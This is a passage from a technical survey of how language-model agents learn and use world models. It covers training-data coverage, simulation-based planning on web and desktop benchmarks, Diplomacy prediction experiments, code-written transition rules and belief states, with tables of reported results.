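| Random walks | 80% | 82% | 0% | 0% | 55% |
| Random walks without revisits | 36% | 33% | 53% | 6% | 14% |
| Optimal plans | 9% | 4% | 59% | 14% | 23% |

Models from all three kinds of training solved at least 97 per cent of new problems of the size seen in training. Solving those problems therefore did not show that a model could tell valid actions from invalid ones.

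The low scores of models trained on optimal plans follow from the training objective. A model that writes plans learns $\pi_b(a \mid s)$, the probability that the behaviour policy takes each action in a given state. An optimal planner never makes a pointless move, so the model learns to give pointless moves a low probability, just as it does for impossible ones. A world model instead learns $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Optimal plans would give it no examples of pointless moves, but would not teach it to reject them.

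The plan-writing models' internal activations contained more information about which actions were valid than their probabilities did. Emami and colleagues trained linear classifiers on these activations, and the classifiers separated valid from invalid actions almost perfectly for all three kinds of training.

*Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 textbook, similarly notes that in games and taxi routes, random play tends to cover the whole state space, while sensible human behaviour covers only a small part. But random play rarely produces long, purposeful sequences, such as the ten right choices in a row that the earlier chain required. The plain random walks in this experiment had at most five steps, and models trained on them never reached a goal on the larger problems. Random clicks in WebShop would rarely end in the right purchase, so a shopping model also needs trajectories from competent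 agents.

### Ten million trajectories

Qwen-AgentWorld, the model that proposed revised tool calls in the Dual-Frontier experiments, shows how far developers have scaled this approach. Zuo, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, drew on more than 10 million trajectories from seven kinds of environment: software tools, web search, command-line terminals, software engineering, Android phones, web browsers and desktop computers. Training had three stages:

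1. The model learned to predict responses in recorded trajectories, alongside specialist texts in fields such as law and medicine.
2. It trained on 7,094 examples that include written reasoning before each prediction.
3. Reinforcement learning used 92,308 further trajectories, with one prediction from each. A judge model scored the predictions, and automatic checks verified some of them.

On the team's benchmark of 2,170 real responses, a judge model scored each prediction from 0 to 100 for qualities such as format and factual accuracy. The 397-billion-parameter version averaged 58.7, compared with 54.7 for its base model and 58.3 for GPT-5.4, the best of the other models tested. The 35-billion-parameter version gained more from the training, rising from 47.7 to 56.4.

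Scores varied more between environments than between the best models. The larger version scored 68.5 on software engineering but 37.8 on search, where a correct response depends on facts from a changing web. Training did not improve its predictions for software tools, which scored 68.3 before and 68.2 after.

Some of the improvement carried over to environments outside the training data. In a separate experiment, the team applied reinforcement learning on terminal sessions alone to a model without world-model training. Its terminal score rose from 32.8 to 47.0, and its search score rose from 20.2 to 32.0 even though that stage included no search data. Counting the recordings for each environment would not measure this transfer.

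The trajectories also teach less than their number suggests. Many tool responses repeat the request, so in the first training stage the team kept only 5 per cent of the most repetitive ones in the loss. The team also removed steps in phone, browser and desktop recordings where nothing visibly changed, usually because the system was slow. But this filter would also remove clicks that really have no effect, leaving the model with fewer examples of such actions.

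As in ALFWorld, the model needs a detailed description of the starting state. When the team trained a tool-using agent in simulation without detailed instructions for the simulator, the agent's success rate on the Tool Decathlon benchmark fell slightly, from 32.4 to 31.5 per cent. With instructions that described the hidden state and specified how the tools should respond, the success rate rose to 36.1 per cent.

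### Coverage when the training data are unknown

An engineer usually cannot compute a coverage coefficient for a language model, because developers rarely publish their pretraining data and outsiders don't know how often it contains each state and action. The data might also include a tool's manual or a game's source code. Even with complete records, a coefficient based on exact matches would be infinite for almost any plan, because long texts seldom repeat word for word.

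A more useful measure must treat some different texts as the same state. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) describes a model that learned to predict the meaning of the next ALFWorld observation but omitted the objects' numbers. Such predictions may be enough to judge whether a plan is sensible, but the agent needs the numbers to type commands such as "take pillow 1 from bed 1".

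Word overlap is a poor guide to which differences matter. Huang and colleagues removed either irrelevant products or the target product from WebShop pages. Overlap with the real page was 0.80 without the irrelevant products and 0.96 without the target, even though only the second change broke the agent's next action. They therefore compare how likely a fixed language model considers the next recorded action $a^*$ after the predicted response $\hat s$ and after the real one $s$:

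$$R = -\left|\,\bar\ell(a^* \mid h, \hat s) - \bar\ell(a^* \mid h, s)\,\right|$$

Here $h$ is the history and $\bar\ell$ is the action's average log probability per token. Further training with this reward cut Qwen3-0.6B's false successes in TextWorld from 85 to 19. The reward checks only the recorded action, so it can miss an error that matters only for an alternative action the planner is considering.

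Another substitute for a coverage coefficient is to measure accuracy on data excluded from training, such as all trajectories from one agent or one task. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to predict what a machine-learning program will print, including error messages and validation scores. The training data contain 497,056 runs of programs written by five language models, and 59 per cent of the runs crashed or timed out. The model's predictions matched the real output for 77.9 per cent of new programs on tasks seen in training, but only 53.3 per cent on three excluded tasks. DeepSeek, a general model without this training, scored about 41 per cent on the tasks seen in training and 42 per cent on the excluded ones, so the excluded tasks were probably not much harder.

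Finding a similar program in the training data is weaker evidence of coverage. When Ko and colleagues copied the output of the most similar training program, that output was correct only 28 per cent of the time, because programs that differ by one line can produce different errors.

Developers can also broaden the data without measuring coverage. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) describes a dataset in which each trajectory comes from one of twelve agents and many trajectories are cut off at random points. But twelve agents with similar habits may add little variety, and some gaps may remain however many agents contribute. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) reports that language models poorly simulate situations missing from the event log, in a setting where other actors also affect the outcome.

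A planner can check the model's confidence without access to the training data. MLE-World's first output token gives the predicted type of error or indicates no error, and Ko and colleagues use that token's probability as a confidence score. When they sorted the 1,700 held-out programs into five groups by confidence, accuracy rose steadily from the least to the most confident group. But all of these programs came from tasks in the training data. The score may be least reliable on unfamiliar tasks, because a model may be confident about something new to it, as in the sealed-room test by Wen and colleagues.

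## When language-model agents should rely on simulated outcomes

Some actions on a computer are hard to undo, such as sending a message or deleting a file, so an agent may benefit from a preview of the result. A web agent that plans by simulation repeats four steps:

1. A language model proposes several actions, such as clicking one of three buttons.
2. A world model, often the same language model with different instructions, describes the page that each action would lead to. It may continue the rollout for a few more steps.
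3. A judge, usually also a language model, scores each rollout by its progress towards the goal.
4. The agent carries out the action with the best score and reads the real page.

WebDreamer (Gu et al., 2024) was an early agent that used a language model to simulate the outcomes of its actions. Its predictions rely on what the model learned about websites in training. *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo et al., 2025) compared WebDreamer with acting without simulation on WebArena, a set of website tasks, and OSWorld, a set of tasks in desktop programs. With three language models, WebDreamer raised the success rate by 1 to 3 percentage points on each benchmark. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet on OSWorld, it used about seven times as many input tokens as acting without simulation. Simulating more than two steps ahead did not raise success further and sometimes lowered it.

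Always following a simulator can do harm, as it did in most of the Dual-Frontier tests with tool calls. The predictions may be wrong, or the agent may misuse correct ones.

### Worlds with other players

*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* tests predictions in settings where other people also act. One setting is Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe. All players write their orders in secret, then carry them out at the same time. Fixed rules determine the next board, so a rules engine can check any prediction.

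The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models on records of human games. The model received every player's orders in one version of the task and only the agent's own orders, which are all a real player would know, in the other. The table shows how often the model predicted the entire next board correctly, both overall and in movement phases, when units fight over territory.

| Model size | Training examples | All orders | All orders, movement | Own orders | Own orders, movement |
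|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 5,000 | 48.9% | 11.3% | 16.2% | 0.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 20,000 | 59.7% | 23.6% | 20.1% | 1.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 320,000 | 88.4% | 77.0% | 25.4% | 1.9% |
| 8 billion | 20,000 | 65.1% | 30.8% | 20.8% | 1.8% |
| 8 billion | 320,000 | 93.8% | 87.7% | 24.4% | 1.9% |

With more training data, the models learned the rules but improved little at predicting outcomes from only one player's orders. For the smaller model, the gap between the two tasks grew from 33 to 63 points. In movement phases, a trivial rule that carries out that player's orders and leaves everyone else in place was right 1.9 per cent of the time, and no model given only those orders did better.

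To see why, write $h$ for the history, $a$ for the agent's orders, $b$ for everyone else's and $o'$ for the next board. Then

$$P(o' \mid h, a) = \sum_b P(b \mid h, a)\; P(o' \mid h, a, b)$$

Predicting the next board depends on knowing the rules of the game, which the recordings teach well, and on predicting what the opponents will do. When asked for the opponents' orders as well, the 8-billion-parameter model got 31 per cent of them right. DipNet, a program trained on far more human games, got 46 per cent. If a board has 20 opposing units and each guess is independently right 46 per cent of the time, all 20 are right less than once in five million boards. Even with the exact rules engine applied to DipNet's guesses, only 0.1 per cent of the predicted boards in movement phases were correct.

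In Diplomacy, the opponents' orders are missing from every input, however many games the log contains. By contrast, recordings of weaker players could have corrected the thin coverage in the TextWorld data, which lacked failures. The opponents' orders are part of the disturbance $w_t$ in the transition rule, so even a perfect model could not reliably predict the next board and could only give correct probabilities for it. The 20.8 per cent score is therefore partly a limit of the task, and the experiment doesn't show how much a better model of the opponents could add. Including three earlier phases of history raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score only to 21.1 per cent. In games where players exchange messages, showing the messages to a fine-tuned model made no difference.

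Coverage still matters in one respect, because probabilities learned from human players may be wrong for other opponents.

A simulation that omits other people is more useful when the agent's own action largely determines the result. The study's other setting is Polymarket, where people trade shares whose prices reflect the chance of a future event. The task was to predict whether a price would rise, fall or stay the same over the next hour. Knowing the other traders' orders raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by about 22 points when the agent did nothing, but by only about 1 point when the agent placed a large order.

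### What hidden moves do to a planner

A planner that relies on a single predicted board can choose badly even if that board is the most likely one. Suppose an attack gains one supply centre (a province that players compete for) if a neighbour's army leaves, and loses two if it stays. If the army leaves 60 per cent of the time, the most likely result is a gain of one, but the average is $0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 2 = -0.2$, so holding position would be better.

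A model can also predict different outcomes for two actions that have the same result. The researchers changed the agent's orders and used the engine to find cases where the change made no difference to the next board. The 8-billion-parameter model still predicted different boards in 60 per cent of these cases when given only the agent's orders, and in 29 per cent when given everyone's. A model that has to fill in the opponents' orders may fill in different ones for each candidate action, and the planner then wrongly attributes the resulting difference to its own action. Testing every candidate against the same sets of simulated opposing orders would remove this source of noise.

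In the same study, an agent used the smaller model trained on 320,000 examples to choose among candidate orders in each movement phase. When the model received the opponents' real orders, the agent choosing among ten candidates gained nearly as many supply centres as it did with the rules engine. When the model received only the agent's orders, the predicted gain grew with the number of candidates but the realised gain did not, another instance of the optimizer's curse.

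The 8-billion-parameter model overestimated how often whole plans would succeed. An agent succeeded if it had at least as many supply centres after ten phases as at the start. With only the agent's own orders as input, the success rate was 82.8 per cent in the model, but 42.2 per cent when the researchers replayed the same orders in the engine. With all orders as input, the rates were 55.6 per cent in the model and 50.6 per cent in the engine. An agent playing directly in the engine succeeded in 65.0 per cent of games. That agent saw the real board before each move, so prediction error does not explain the whole gap between its success rate and those of the replayed plans. The opponents were all copies of one deterministic program, DipNet, so a planner with access to it could have computed their orders.

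Imagined games were more useful for training. A policy trained on 1,000 successful real games succeeded in 47.5 per cent of tests. Adding 1,000 imagined games raised this to 53.5 per cent, and adding 1,000 more real games instead raised it to 54.0 per cent. With 200 test games, each rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The world model that produced the imagined games had learned from 320,000 real examples. A policy that started from the world model's weights and trained on the original 1,000 real games succeeded in 59.5 per cent of tests.

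### An exact simulator that agents misuse

In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave agents a copy of the environment in which to try actions first, so every simulated outcome was correct. The four tasks were crossing a grid with holes, navigating a home, moving objects with a robot arm and pushing boxes in the puzzle game Sokoban.

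| Model | Runs with at least one simulation | Success without simulator | Success with simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | over 99% | 35% | 27% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |

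Access to the simulator lowered success for six of the nine models. Requiring the agents to simulate before acting lowered average success. The agents often simulated and replanned repeatedly without making progress, and sometimes misread the simulated result. Many used the simulator to confirm a single guess instead of comparing alternatives. Runs with more simulations failed more often, although difficult problems may cause both.

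The test's rules may account for some of the harm. In Qian and colleagues' algorithm, simulated and real actions count towards the same step limit, so an agent that simulates every move has half as many real moves. The models tested also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may handle simulation better. GPT-5 already benefited from simulation on the grid task, where its success rose from 77 to 89 per cent.

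On questions about images, the simulator was a video generator, and GPT-5 never called it. Every model had almost the same accuracy with and without the simulator. Qian and colleagues suggest having an agent simulate several hypotheses and pick the one that best fits what it observes, but they did not test this.

### Retrieving documentation

A language model may know roughly how desktop programs work but not which menu contains a particular command. R-WoM, proposed by Mei and colleagues, looks up such details by rewriting the task as a search query and retrieving five passages from a library of tutorials. The world model uses these passages for both prediction and scoring. The judge ranks the candidate actions against one another instead of scoring each separately.

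| Benchmark | Model | Acting directly | Tutorials only | WebDreamer | R-WoM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 26.4% | 30.8% | 28.4% | 37.5% |
| OSWorld | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.4% | 22.2% | 23.5% | 26.0% |
| OSWorld | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.5% | 27.8% | 31.2% | 38.5% |
| WebArena | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 21.8% | 22.4% | 24.5% | 28.5% |
| WebArena | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27.7% | 30.7% | 29.8% | 33.2% |
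| WebArena | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.9% | 32.8% | 31.9% | 34.6% |

R-WoM did best in every comparison. Its new ranking method may explain some of the gain, but the tutorials matter too, since success rose further when people picked the most relevant tutorial by hand. R-WoM also improved as it simulated more steps, up to about three.

These tests used only tasks that had a tutorial, including 87 of OSWorld's 361. For OSWorld tasks without one, Mei and colleagues had a language model write tutorials from other agents' recorded trajectories. Using these tutorials, R-WoM beat acting directly by about 3.5 points with each of three Claude models, while WebDreamer did slightly worse than acting directly with two of them.

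Retrieval improves average accuracy but doesn't reliably show when a task is unfamiliar, because the search returns passages even when none of them fit. A request to calculate employees' ages from their birthdays, for example, brought up instructions for formatting dates. A low relevance score could serve as a warning, but a highly relevant page may still describe an old version of the program.

### Writing the model as code

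A language model can also write the transition rule as a program, which then makes all the predictions. Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026), in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, accept such a program if it runs safely and never breaks stated conditions, such as a count staying at or above zero. They tested this on three small simulated worlds, whose rules they described to the language model in words. The programs were exact in all 24 rollouts of 20 steps. When the same language model predicted each next state itself, it made at least one mistake in every rollout.

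The programs avoid accumulated error only if they are correct, and passing the checks does not guarantee that. When a weaker language model wrote the programs, they all passed, but none had all the rules right.

If nobody can state the rules, the language model has to infer them from recordings. Given 1,000 recorded transitions from random actions, it wrote programs that answered 43 per cent of test questions correctly. The programs scored the same when values were ten times larger than usual, while an ordinary neural network trained on the same data fell from 40 per cent to zero. Larger language models did no better. One with 30 billion parameters wrote programs that reproduced about 90 per cent of the recorded transitions but answered only 33 per cent of the test questions correctly.

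The obstacle was weak excitation, meaning that the recordings did not exercise every part of the world's dynamics. One of the worlds simulates a software project in which the number of new bugs at each step depends on the accumulated technical debt, divided by 4 and rounded down. If the debt never exceeds 3 in the recordings, this term is always zero, and a program that omits it passes every test against those recordings.

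A better approach is to keep every program that fits the data. Schwoebel and colleagues started with 108 candidate rules and dropped each one as soon as an observed transition contradicted it. When they chose the action on which the remaining candidates disagreed most, they identified the true rule after 11.2 transitions on average, compared with 14.7 when they chose actions at random. With random actions, they never identified two of the five rules.

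A planner could use the same disagreement as a warning before it acts. A single accepted program can't provide this warning because its predictions are equally definite in every situation. However, like the members of an ensemble, the candidates can all make the same wrong prediction.

### Keeping a belief about the current state

Sometimes the agent is uncertain about the current state of the world. Suppose a mug is in one of five cupboards, each equally likely. If the agent simulates opening the first cupboard, the simulator may predict that the mug is there without showing that the chance is only one in five. A *belief* assigns a probability to each possible state, given everything observed so far. If the first cupboard is empty, its probability drops to zero and each of the others rises to one quarter.

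In *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026) let agents query such a belief in plain language, for instance to ask where an object might be. They combined it with a simple simulator that checks whether an action is valid. Agents with both additions outperformed the original agents for all three language models and all three text games tested.

On its own, a memory of past observations helped agents less than the belief did. When objects appeared in some places more often than in others, agents given the probabilities found them sooner than agents given only a list of possible places.

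The results show the value of an accurate belief, which Kumar and colleagues built by hand from the games' rules. In one task, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find an egg that the game had put in the rubbish bin. Without the belief, it ran out of steps searching other places, including some where the game never puts eggs. It found the egg when it had the belief, which gave it a list of the possible places.

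An agent can use a belief to notice missing information that the designer anticipated, and so look before it acts, but not to identify a possibility the belief leaves out. If the mug were in the dishwasher and the belief covered only cupboards, the agent would have to open all five to rule out every location on its list. In Diplomacy, a useful belief would need realistic probabilities for the opponents' orders, which the fine-tuned models did not provide.

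### Checking against real observations

The most general safeguard is to act, compare the real result with the prediction, and replan if they differ. In the Diplomacy study, the researchers scored how well the 8-billion-parameter model placed units and scored 100 for a perfect board. With only the agent's orders, the score at the fifth step was 55.4 when the model continued from its own predictions and 86.5 when it received the real board before each prediction. (Assuming that nothing moves already scores about 82 over a single step.)

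In *MCP-Cosmos*, Ganapavarapu and Patel (2026) tested agents that planned all their tool calls in simulation and then carried them out without revising the plan. The agents used software tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to tools. They were compared with a baseline agent that had no simulator but saw each real result before choosing the next call.

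On 24 tasks, a judge model gave the baseline 46.8 out of 100 for fulfilling the request and gave the six agents with simulators between 31.4 and 38.5. All six chose the inputs for their tool calls more accurately than the baseline, scoring 40 to 66 against its 31. None of their calls failed, compared with 22 per cent of the baseline's. Simulation seems to have improved individual calls, but losing real feedback probably hurt the overall result. The comparison added simulation and removed real feedback at the same time, so it can't separate their effects.

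A mismatch between the predicted and actual outcomes can reveal an error that nobody anticipated, including one shared by every model in an ensemble. It is less informative when other people also act, since almost every prediction of a Diplomacy movement phase contains at least one error. The agent also sees the mismatch only after acting, which is too late to prevent a mistaken purchase or file deletion. In those cases, the agent can often take a reversible step first, such as opening the order summary, and compare the real page with its prediction before confirming.
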